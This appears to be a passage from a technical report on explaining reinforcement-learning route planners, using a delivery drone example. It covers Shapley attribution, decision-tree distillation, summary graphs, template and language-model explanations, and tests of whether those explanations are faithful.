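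If the planner has a separate critic for each factor, a developer can connect the sensor readings to the factors. Suppose a gust makes the drone leave Ridge for River, and wind has a Shapley value of 1.6 for River's advantage over Ridge. That advantage is the sum of the differences in distance, energy and safety. By the last of the four conditions above, wind's Shapley value is also a sum, for example 0.1 for distance, 0.3 for energy and 1.2 for safety. The developer could then explain that the wind changed the choice mainly by making Ridge less safe. None of the three studies includes this step, and any error in the critics would carry over into the Shapley values.

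An investigator still needs attribution when the inputs may have been wrong. Suppose low sun creates a false obstacle in the depth image and the drone swerves into a tree. The critics would show that the planner swerved for safety, but this faithful explanation wouldn't reveal the fault. A high score for the depth image, with a heat map centred on empty sky, would direct the investigator to the camera. They could then remove the false obstacle from the recorded image and run the same version of the planner on it to see whether the swerve disappears, which would show that the false obstacle caused it.

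## Describing how the planner behaves across many routes

Removing a false obstacle and rerunning the planner explains one swerve, but a developer deciding whether to release the planner needs to know what it will do on thousands of flights. The developer can turn the policy into rules that a person can read, or summarise its behaviour by picking out important moments or drawing a graph of typical situations.

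### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with an action at the end of each branch. Developers can distil a trained network into a tree by fitting the tree to imitate the network. The tree is then a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the policy. Saulières counts 34 works that use surrogates to explain policies, and half of them use decision trees.

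Recording the network's flights and fitting a tree to them usually isn't enough. The tree makes small errors, which take the drone into situations that the network never reached, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that avoids this by flying the tree as well:

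1. Fly the network, and record each situation with the network's action.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, favouring situations where the choice of action matters most.
3. Fit a tree to the sample.
4. Fly the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation that the tree reaches. Add this to the earlier record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best in testing.

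In step 2, the chance of drawing a situation s is proportional to

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the best and worst actions. At the depot, the critic's estimates run from −10.7 for River to −12.0 for Direct, so the weight is 1.3. If the drone is beside a building and a wrong turn would cost 40, the weight is about 40, and VIPER draws that moment about thirty times as often. A developer who mainly wants to understand route choices should therefore fit a separate tree to departures only.

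The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to play perfectly, while DAgger, a similar procedure without the weights, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify. Their 769-node tree is small enough for that, but few people could read it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) trims distilled trees step by step and measures readability by the number of leaves (the final actions). In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues point out that size isn't all that matters, because a single decision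 uses only one branch. A tree seven questions deep can have 128 leaves, but following one decision takes at most seven questions. That may suit an operator checking one route, but a developer approving the planner has to understand all 128 leaves.

### A small tree for the delivery drone

Suppose a developer records which route the network chooses in 10,000 simulated departures, with different battery charges, winds and crowds on the riverbank. Usable charge is what the battery holds beyond its safety reserve. VIPER might produce this tree:

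- Is the usable charge below 84 Wh?
  - Yes: take Direct.
  - No: is it below 90 Wh?
    - Yes: take Ridge.
    - No: are River's expected safety events above 0.05?
      - Yes: take Ridge.
      - No: take River.

These limits match the energy that Ridge and River need and the safety threshold calculated earlier.

But the tree does not take wind into account. Without its tailwind, Ridge might need 100 Wh, which would raise its cost from 11.5 to 12.3. If a crowd also raised River's expected safety events to 0.08, River's cost would be 12.7 and the network would choose Direct, at 12.0. From the tree, the developer would expect the drone to fly over the ridge whenever the riverbank is crowded, but in still air it would fly across the town, with five times Ridge's expected safety events.

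A larger tree could include the wind. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Leaves | Agreement with the network | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Low battery charge |
| 4 | 97% | Ridge without its tailwind |
| 7 | 99% | Tailwinds of medium strength |
| 150 | 99.9% | Very little, but the tree is too long to read |

Even 99% agreement can hide a serious error. If crowds and still air coincide on 1% of departures, a tree could be wrong every time they do and still reach 99%. (The section on testing accuracy covers how to measure agreement.)

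The last few percent need so many leaves because each question tests only one input. When there is enough charge for either route, Ridge has a lower cost than River if Ridge's energy use in watt-hours is below 44 + 800x, where x is River's expected number of safety events. On a graph, this boundary is a sloping line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of separate questions.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) had the same difficulty with a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They gave the tree an extra input that combines the pole's angle with how fast it is tipping, and a tree seven questions deep kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. For the drone, the extra input could be the difference in cost between River and Ridge. This would shorten the tree, but it would also combine distance, energy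 and safety into a single number again.

### Planners that are readable from the start

A developer can also train a readable policy directly, without copying a neural network. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) grows a decision tree during training and evaluates it on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that such methods generally can't use neural networks to help with learning, while trees distilled from a network perform poorly if a tree can't approximate the network well.

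Engineers often write the upper levels of a robot's behaviour by hand, as rules or as a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree organises tasks, such as flying to the next waypoint, and each task returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its tasks in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries its tasks in order until one succeeds. A delivery drone might have a fallback node that first tries to follow the planned route, then to hold position and plan again, and finally to land at the nearest safe spot.

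A developer can see from this tree when the drone will abandon its route and land. But the tree doesn't show why the planned route was River, and the task "follow the planned route" may itself contain a neural network. Similarly, a written rule such as "return if the usable charge falls below 20 Wh" specifies when to turn back but doesn't compare routes.

*Interpretable and Secure Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Assisted Communication* (Quan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to choose where a drone should go to serve its users, and a tree search to get it there without a collision. At each step the search covers nine combinations of turning and changing speed. It simulates many sequences of moves and spends more time on the ones that have done well so far.

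Quan and colleagues call the method interpretable because the search produces decision paths. Unlike the output of an ordinary policy network, these paths show which alternatives the planner evaluated. They aren't easy to read, though, because there are already 729 possible sequences three steps ahead. The search also scores an unfinished path only by how close it brings the drone to its goal, so the paths would not help someone who wants to know about energy use.

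### Picking out the moments that matter

A developer could also watch the policy fly. Because most of a flight is uneventful, HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects short clips around the moments with the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions. VIPER uses the same gap as its weight, and Chen and colleagues used a similar one to find the critical points of a robot's route. The highest-scoring moments can look alike, so a variant of HIGHLIGHTS also selects clips that differ from one another.

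For the delivery drone, the clips would mostly show close passes by buildings, with gaps of around 40. The choice of River at the depot, with a gap of only 1.3, would probably never appear. A developer who wants to see how the planner trades distance against safety could run the same selection on departures alone.

The gap also depends on the critic. If the critic has not learned about new cranes along the water, flying near one will look unimportant and the summary will leave it out. A few randomly chosen flights would give the developer some chance of noticing.

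### Safety on a graph of situations

A graph can cover the routine parts of a flight as well. CAPS groups similar situations from up to 500 recorded time steps and labels each group using descriptions the user provides. Arrows between the groups show the policy's actions and the probability of each transition. For the drone, an arrow might lead from "over the river, strong headwind" to "over the river, low battery" with a probability of 0.3.

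*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS, from the same group, to show safety. It fits two critics to the finished policy. One estimates future task reward, and the other, Q_risk, estimates future violations of safety constraints. The graph shows the average of each estimate for every group of situations. If the planner has a separate safety policy that can take over, the graph also labels each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group.

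Averages can hide a rare danger. If 99 situations in a group have a risk of 0.01 and one has a risk of 0.90, the graph shows about 0.02.

To find weak points in the policy, Shefin and colleagues use the graph as follows:

1. Record 500 runs, build the graph and list the situations where Q_risk for the policy's action is above a threshold.
2. Run the policy another 500 times. In a set share of those situations, replace its action with one from a second policy, trained to cause safety violations.
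3. Build a new graph from these runs and compare it with the first.
4. Add a shield that switches to a safety policy whenever Q_risk is too high, and build the graph again.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, one of them a maze, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Attacking half of the risky situations reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. This measures how much harm a wrong action could do in those situations, but not how often the policy would take one without an attack. The method uses Q_risk both to find weak points and to trigger the shield, so if Q_risk underestimates a danger, the search could miss it and the shield could fail to activate.

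The graph is a fairly rough guide to individual actions. On the navigation task without a maze, it correctly predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions in normal conditions and 42.8% under attack. It predicted between 32% and 34% for the three patched agents, which had extra protection against the attacks. The normalised error in Q_risk ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%, although the paper's introduction gives it as less than 33.5%.

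Shefin and colleagues also ran a user study with 270 people. A third saw only the two critics' estimates at risky moments, a third saw the CAPS graph, and a third saw the xSRL graph, which combines the two. After watching videos of the agent, participants predicted its action in a risky situation, gave the reason for the action and judged whether the agent would reach its goal safely. They also chose the safer of a patched and an unpatched agent. The last column averages the paper's results for the three patches.

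| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agents | Correct answers, patched agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The graphs seem to have helped more than the estimates alone. Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the two works best, but adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for unpatched agents, the ones a developer most needs to recognise. For patched agents, the gain over CAPS is about ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The breakdown by patch shows a much larger gain for one agent, 78.9% against 40.2%, but the 40.2% would have to be about 67.8% to match the reported average of 73.7%.

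People who saw xSRL were also no better than those who saw CAPS at choosing the safer agent, the study's closest task to approving a planner. The videos may have helped all three groups because they showed whether the agent succeeded.

With xSRL, people correctly answered 81.1% and 78.9% of questions about the two agents with a separate safety policy, and 72.2% of questions about the agent that learned the task and safety together. A separate safety policy may therefore make a planner easier to understand, though each figure comes from only 30 people.

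### Explaining the network or flying the tree

The company could also use the tree to choose the drone's routes rather than to explain the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation of an opaque model can't match the model everywhere. In our example, the four-leaf tree mispredicts the network's choice when the riverbank is crowded and the air is still. If the drone followed the tree, the tree would describe its behavior exactly, and the drone would take Ridge in those conditions.

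Bastani and colleagues found a real case of this in a simplified version of Pong. Both the network and a 31-node tree played perfectly in testing. Verification software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The network did not have this failure, so the tree would have been wrong there as an explanation of the network, despite its perfect score.

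However, the tree was easy to repair when used as the player. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top and used the software to prove that the tree would never lose, but they couldn't rule out other failures in the network.

Engineers have made similar repairs to navigation policies. In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) distilled a ground robot's navigation policy into a tree. They report that editing the tree made the robot move more smoothly and get stuck less often, without any retraining. They demonstrated this in simulation and on a real robot. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) developed the approach further with a version of VIPER for robot navigation.

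The main objection to readable policies is that they perform worse. Kohler and colleagues tested this by distilling networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, for simulated control tasks and video games. The smaller policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average performed worse on simulated robots and games. No type was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of readability and performance on Pong, while a small network did on a lunar landing task.

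The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Some relatively readable policies solved tasks with 17 or 20 inputs, but none solved a game with 180. The Florida drone in the previous section has 16 inputs, so a readable policy might work for it, but this would need to be tested.

These weren't navigation tasks. For navigation, Kohler and colleagues cite Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), who showed that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. However, the tree's questions can combine several inputs, and Kohler and colleagues object that the work doesn't establish that people can read such trees. Mazes also don't include wind or battery charge.

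A tree can also reach the goal but move badly on the way. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept the pole up by rapidly switching the direction of its push, while the original network moved the cart smoothly. The paper reports that the pole swung about 0.5 radians either way, but its limit for failure is about 0.21, so at least one figure must be wrong. On a drone, rapid switching could waste energy and wear out the motors, so a developer should measure energy use and motor wear before letting a tree control a flight.

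Camera images are harder still, because a test on a single pixel means very little. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree instead used seven numbers that other software had extracted from the image, such as the position of the ball. A drone's tree could similarly use the distance to the nearest obstacle, but if the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, the drone would still turn the wrong way.

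None of these studies compares a readable planner with a network on the same drone routes, but they suggest using different methods for different tasks. The choice between River, Direct and Ridge depends on a few quantities that people already understand, so a company should try a readable planner there first and keep the network only if it flies measurably better. A network is probably the practical choice for avoiding obstacles from camera images. Its developers can use trees and graphs to look for problems, but they should base approval on tests of the network itself.

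## Putting the explanation into words and on the operator's screen

An operator with a few minutes to approve River can't study a decision tree or a list of critic values, so a program has to turn the values into a sentence or a picture, in units the operator already uses.

### A sentence for River against Direct

Operators can read distances in kilometres directly, but many think of energy as what is left in the battery. If the drone has 120 Wh of usable charge, River's 90 Wh would leave 25% and Direct's 80 Wh would leave 33%. An estimate of 0.03 safety events per flight is easier to picture as 3 events in 100 flights.

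With these units, a sentence template like that of Sukkerd and colleagues could produce:

> River is 1.0 km longer than Direct and leaves 25% of the usable battery instead of 33%, but it reduces the estimated number of safety events from 10 to 3 per 100 flights. With the current weights, this reduction outweighs the extra distance and energy.

The program chooses "longer" or "shorter" from the sign of the difference. It can also leave out differences that are too small to matter, but it should measure their size by cost rather than by the raw numbers. For example, River has 1 more safety event than Ridge in 100 flights, and the two routes differ by 6 Wh in energy. At the present weights, the safety event adds 0.4 to the cost difference and the energy adds 0.3.

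Templates also work for questions about a learned policy's general behaviour, such as when it takes a certain action. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. A program then groups the matching steps from the policy's records and lists what the steps in each group have in common, such as "wind is low AND battery is high". The researchers also tried three language models for this last task, but the models dropped some of the information and made mistakes presenting the rest.

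Fixed wording is also easier to test. Terra and colleagues convert each condition back into a rule and check whether the rules give the same actions as the policy. They also count conditions that appear under more than one action. If "wind is high" were the explanation for both River and Ridge, it would not help an operator predict which of the two the policy would choose.

### A map with the alternatives drawn in

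The Norwegian study *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* combines templates with a map, for officers who supervise a ship's collision avoidance system. The planner does not learn. It simulates a set of manoeuvres, each a constant change to the autopilot's speed and course, and picks the one with the lowest cost. After five seconds it plans again. The cost is the sum of seven parts:

- the risk of collision with other vessels
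- breaches of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea
- a transition cost connected with those rules
- departure from the autopilot's speed
- departure from the autopilot's course
- change from the previous speed
- change from the previous course

The display compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. To keep the text short, the program shows only one part of the cost for each comparison:

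part shown = the part f with the largest f(foil) − f(proposed manoeuvre)

It then replaces the cost with something an officer would recognise and puts this into a template. For collision risk, this is the closest distance between the two vessels, and for the COLREGs it is the rule number.

For our drone, the program would describe River only as shorter than Ridge, because it never shows disadvantages. The minimal sufficient explanation described earlier would be "shorter, although less safe", which is only a few words longer.

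On the map, the proposed manoeuvre is white, the alternative is orange and the original route is a faint red. Dots along the white and orange lines are closer together where the ship would go more slowly. More dots show where the other vessels will probably go. A table beside the map gives the speed and course for each option, with the explanations in tinted boxes underneath. A drone operator's screen could use the same layout, with River and the rejected routes drawn on a map of the town.

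If the explanation appears only when the ship starts to turn, the officer has no time to reject the turn. The software therefore simulates the movement of all the vessels in five-second steps and runs the planner after each step, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings or the predictions become too unreliable. The officer sees the explanation for that future moment. If another vessel changes course in the meantime, the explanation may describe a manoeuvre that the planner will no longer choose. The study didn't test this, because the other vessels always travelled in straight lines.

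### What four ship's officers made of it

The researchers showed videos of four simulated encounters to four experienced officers, who could pause and rewind before accepting or declining each manoeuvre. All four accepted the manoeuvres in the two encounters with a single vessel. When two vessels approached head-on, three officers declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. The fourth accepted and attributed the decision to the comparison with the alternative. One officer declined in the remaining encounter, which also involved several vessels.

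The three refusals show a limit of this kind of explanation. The planner can change only speed and course, so comparing its candidates could not show the officers what would happen if they called the other ships.

The officers then rated the explanations from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral:

| Question | Direction of the ratings |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for supervision | Positive |
| Understanding the system's reasoning | Positive |
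| Having an alternative to compare | Positive |
| Enough information to decide | Uncertain |
| Effect on reacting quickly | Suggests more workload |
| Overall preference | Positive |

One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in encounters with several ships. The researchers conclude that explanations are most valuable in such encounters and can add workload in simple ones, so they suggest showing explanations on request.

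This is a reasonable design idea, but four people cannot settle the matter. Nobody judged the same encounters without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved any decision. The researchers also warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty. (The section on whether explanations are adequate covers how to design a stronger study.)

### How much to say, and how often

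Timing matters even more when the user can't look at a screen. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested spoken explanations on a four-legged robot that guides people along a hallway. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. A conventional planner chose the path, and a language model used at most eight words to describe what was happening.

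Participants tried three versions. The first mentioned only obstacles and spoke every three seconds. The second added the planned route and kept the same interval. The third also included the route, but used more camera images and spoke every two seconds. The second version generally got the highest ratings for trust and satisfaction, so adding the route seems to have helped. Because the third version changed both the camera images and the interval, the experiment can't show whether people disliked the frequency or the messages themselves.

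The published examples also show that a language model can stray from its instructions and data. Two of the three are nine words long. One of these, from the version without route data, ends with "Continue forward safely". The model had received a list of obstacles but no planned path, so it had no data on whether the robot would go forward.

For the delivery drone, a sensible starting point would be to show how River compares with Direct and Ridge before approval, then show nothing more unless the drone leaves the route.

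### A language model that chooses the explanation tool

A template can't answer a question that its designer did not foresee. *TalkToAgent*, the system in which Kim and colleagues use a language model to split a reward, also lets users ask questions in their own words. It divides the work between five roles, each played by a language model:

- The coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool. The tools calculate Shapley values for the inputs, break down the expected reward, or simulate a different action or controller.
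- The explainer describes the resulting charts in a short paragraph.
- The coder writes any new code, such as a simple controller that the user wants to compare with the learned policy.
- The evaluator checks whether the new controller does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests repairs when the code fails.

On 90 test questions, the coordinator chose the right tool 97.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples. With a much smaller model and no examples, it chose correctly 85.0% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the final explanations were correct. None of the five roles checks the explainer's text, which Kim and colleagues evaluated only by reading sample answers.

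One of those answers gives a reason that the data do not support. When a user asks what the water-tank controller is trying to achieve in the long run, the explainer replies that the controller is mainly reducing the error in one tank, because that tank has the largest penalty just after the action. But a large penalty only shows that the water level is far from its target. Similarly, distance is the largest part of River's cost, but it counts against River in the comparison with Direct.

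The tools can be wrong too. According to a note in the paper's supplement, one explanation changed slightly after the researchers corrected an error in their Shapley code.

### How often generated explanations are wrong

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) evaluated explanations written by language models. They trained policies for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For 15 situations in each task, they gave the language models the state, the policy's action and a score for each input's influence, and asked for an explanation.

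The researchers rated each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. A sound explanation describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the goal. A faithful one, in their sense, mentions the inputs with the highest influence scores. The table gives the average soundness on the landing task, where the fidelity scores were similar.

| Language model | One prompt | Critique and revision | Fine-tuning |
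|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

With one prompt, the large general-purpose models gave wrong explanations 27% to 42% of the time. A typical error was reversing the effect of an engine. In the critique method, the model criticises its own explanation, rewrites it and scores the result, for four rounds. Fine-tuning, which is further training, used 500 checked explanations per task. It helped the smallest model most, although that model also reached 2.00 without it when a stronger model criticised and scored its explanations.

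These are older models, and o1-preview already had a perfect score, so current models would probably do better on tasks this simple. Even a perfect score would not prove that an explanation matches the policy, because the influence scores can mislead in the ways described earlier.

The instructions also pushed the models to justify every action, even if the policy fired the wrong engine. The prompt asked how the action helped the spacecraft land safely, and the critic's instructions ruled out criticising the action itself.

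Language models often don't know enough to recognise such an error unaided. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three models questions about seven simulated tasks, such as which action is worst or which situation is safer, and used software to calculate the exact answers. On deliberately difficult cases, the models averaged 85%, 70% and 43%, while random answers averaged 51%. The questions were about the tasks rather than any policy's reasons, but a model that can't identify the worst action is unlikely to explain reliably why a planner avoided it.

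### A reason that the planner never used

Access to the planner's data makes a large difference. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for scientists who plan a simulated rover's route between drilling sites. The planner searches through simulated journeys and does not learn. The assistant can rerun the planner under new conditions, such as a different order of sites. Its instructions require it to take every factual claim from a tool or the user's question and to use the science team's vocabulary.

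The researchers tested the assistant on 115 questions, adding one safeguard at a time. The scores below are for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Question only | 26.7% |
| With the instructions | 56.1% |
| With the instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| With mission documents, code and planner data as well | 90.9% |

The remaining errors can be hard to spot. When a user asked how much time was left in the 24-hour plan, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours of that time, a figure no tool had supplied.

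Other answers got the planner's reasoning wrong. The rover's planner selects possible drilling sites using a weighted sum of the ice's expected scientific value and the uncertainty about it. For some wordings of the same question, the assistant said that value came first and uncertainty only broke ties. For our drone, the equivalent would be "The planner puts safety first and uses distance only to break ties." An operator who believed this would expect the drone to take Ridge, the safest route.

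Ho and colleagues found that the unfaithful answers were about planner features that the documents did not cover. A company could therefore prevent some errors by writing down how its planner weighs each factor and giving the assistant that description. The assistant is also slow, taking about 11 seconds to answer with GPT-5.4 and 30 with Opus 4.8, which may be acceptable before departure but not during a swerve.

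Using a second language model to check the text is a weaker safeguard. In Belouadah and colleagues' main test, three models voting together caught only 66% of the unsound explanations. The models tended to approve fluent text that was only partly correct. Ho and colleagues compared two language models' ratings of 50 answers with their own. Opus 4.8 agreed with them 87.8% of the time, but GPT-5.4 agreed only 50% of the time, so they rejected GPT-5.4's judgements.

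An ordinary program could compare every number in the text with the planner's records, which would catch the invented 1.4 hours. It would probably miss the false claim about ties, because value and uncertainty are both real factors and the text is wrong only about how they relate. For a route approval, it would therefore be safer to use the language model to interpret the operator's question and a template to present the reasons.

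## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

The template sentence that compares River with Direct lists 3 safety events per 100 flights for River. A developer can check whether this figure is faithful by testing the planner itself, but checking whether it is factually correct requires real or simulated flights.

### Adding up the factors

The developer's quickest check is to add up the factor critics' estimates for each action, compare the sum with the value the planner used, and confirm that the planner took the action with the highest sum. The estimates for River, −5.0, −4.5 and −1.2, add up to −10.7. If the planner's log has −10.2 instead, the explanation has left out something worth 0.5, such as a shaping reward, or the critics come from a different version of the planner.

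A sum can be correct even when two of its parts are wrong, if their errors cancel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods whose scores always add up to the change in the output, such as exact Shapley values, pass the check automatically. For these methods, the check can only catch software errors. If the planner has a separate actor, or the developer fitted the critics to a finished policy, a correct sum also doesn't show that the policy used the critics' numbers.

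### Changing the inputs that the explanation names

If a drone swerved because of a crane, it should stop swerving when the developer removes the crane from its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two standard measures based on removing inputs. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls without the highest-scoring inputs, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those inputs left. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

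*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same approach for critical moments. Researchers disturb the moments that an explanation lists as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. To compare two explanation methods fairly, they disturb the same number of moments for each.

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of learned policies, also measures stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, because a program that always gave safety as the reason would be perfectly stable even when safety wasn't the reason.

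Infidelity is a stricter measure, because it also tests the size of each score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here x is the actual input, I is the change the developer subtracts from it, and f is the network's output. The scores φ predict that the output will change by φ·I, and lower infidelity is better.

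The two-input controller from the section on sensor readings shows how much the result depends on the changes tested. It turned at 20°/s when both an obstacle and wind were present, and the Shapley values were 13 for the obstacle and 5 for the wind. A simpler method, which scores each input by the effect of removing only that input, gives 16 and 8.

| Removed | Actual change | Shapley prediction | Simpler method's prediction |
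|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Wind | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 18 | 18 | 24 |

If all three rows count equally, infidelity is 6 for the Shapley values and 12 for the simpler method. Without the last row, the values are 9 and 0, so the simpler method scores better. A developer should therefore decide which changes to test before comparing methods, and choose changes that could happen in flight.

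Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran into a similar problem with trained agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They tested five kinds of saliency map on agents that play Atari video games. They covered the whole image with black or random noise, then uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones. As they did so, they measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned.

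On Pac-Man, Puri and colleagues' method scored 1.70 with black, while a map of random scores got 0.06. With noise, the method scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. On two other games, the random map beat every method when the researchers used noise. Using noise to generate the maps as well improved the results with noise, but lowered the results with black to about the level of a random map.

A good score may therefore show only that a map predicts how the network responds to one kind of damage. Blacking out pixels could be especially misleading in a drone's depth image. If each pixel gives a distance, setting it to zero makes an obstacle appear right against the lens instead of removing one. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) fills the hidden pixels from a reference chosen for each environment, which may be more realistic.

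### Moving the object instead of hiding the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) avoided unrealistic images by changing the game itself and rendering a new image from it. They had first reviewed 46 claims that researchers made using saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation for an agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

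Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The claim was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks to one side, the highlight faded, and when they shifted them to the other, it grew stronger, although the tunnel was still there both times.

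In another game, Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees but left the maps much the same, so nobody could have used the maps to predict which change would do the most harm. Moving enemies closer to the player also barely changed how strongly the maps highlighted them.

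These are old experiments on games. They refute general claims that people based on saliency maps, but a map could still be accurate for its own frame. In Breakout, for example, Atrey and colleagues compared maps and did not measure where the agent aimed. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports a similar mismatch for simulated robot arms. Two agents encountered a distracting object with a different shape from their target. One agent's map showed high saliency on the object and the other's showed very little, yet both agents' performance fell by more than 70%. Low saliency is therefore weak evidence that an object won't harm performance.

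For the drone, the developer can move the crane in the simulator, generate a new depth image and run the flight again. Even this may change more than intended. For example, removing a building also removes the turbulence behind it, so a different path could be a response to the wind. If the controller has a memory, the developer should make the change before the flight starts, or the controller may still be responding to images from before the change.

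### Randomising the network

A map that traces the outlines of buildings looks sensible regardless of what the network has learned. To test whether the map depends on that learning, a developer replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and generates the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

Huber and colleagues randomized the agent's network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, for 1,000 situations in each of four games. Most kinds of map changed considerably. Noise Sensitivity maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the greatest effect on the agent's choice. Noise Sensitivity measured changes across all the actions at once. When the researchers measured only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the output layer.

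*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends checking the model's accuracy as well as the explanation. An unchanged explanation is a bad sign only if the randomised network performs worse.

Passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the network in some way. Mehmeti and colleagues' misleading scores for the no-fly zone would probably pass, since they depend on the network's weights.

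The test also works for text explanations. If the program still reports 3 safety events per 100 River flights after the developer randomises the safety critic, that figure does not come from the critic.

### Measuring how often a surrogate agrees

For a surrogate such as a decision tree, the usual measure is simple:

agreement = situations where the tree and the network choose the same action ÷ all situations tested

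*ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* both use this measure. It works well for a choice between three routes, but for a continuous action such as turn rate, the developer must also decide how close two values must be to count as the same.

A single average can hide failures in rare conditions, such as a crowded riverbank in still air. The developer should therefore create test departures in these conditions and report agreement separately for each group, using large groups. If the tree and the network agree on all 100 departures in a group, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%, because the 95% upper limit after no disagreements is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 departures without a disagreement.

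Accuracy should also be reported separately for dangerous conditions, because the graph that Shefin and colleagues built predicted an agent's actions less accurately when the agent was under attack.

Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the tree and the network base their decisions on the same factors. If every test departure with a full battery also had a tailwind, a tree that checks the battery could agree every time with a network that responds to the wind. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) make the broader objection that agreement with a network is only agreement with another black box, and nobody knows why it decides as it does.

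### Testing a written explanation claim by claim

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test explanations written by a language model. The system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. For example, if the draft gives a nearby iron deposit as the reason for an action, FAX removes the iron and runs the policy again. If the action stays the same, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

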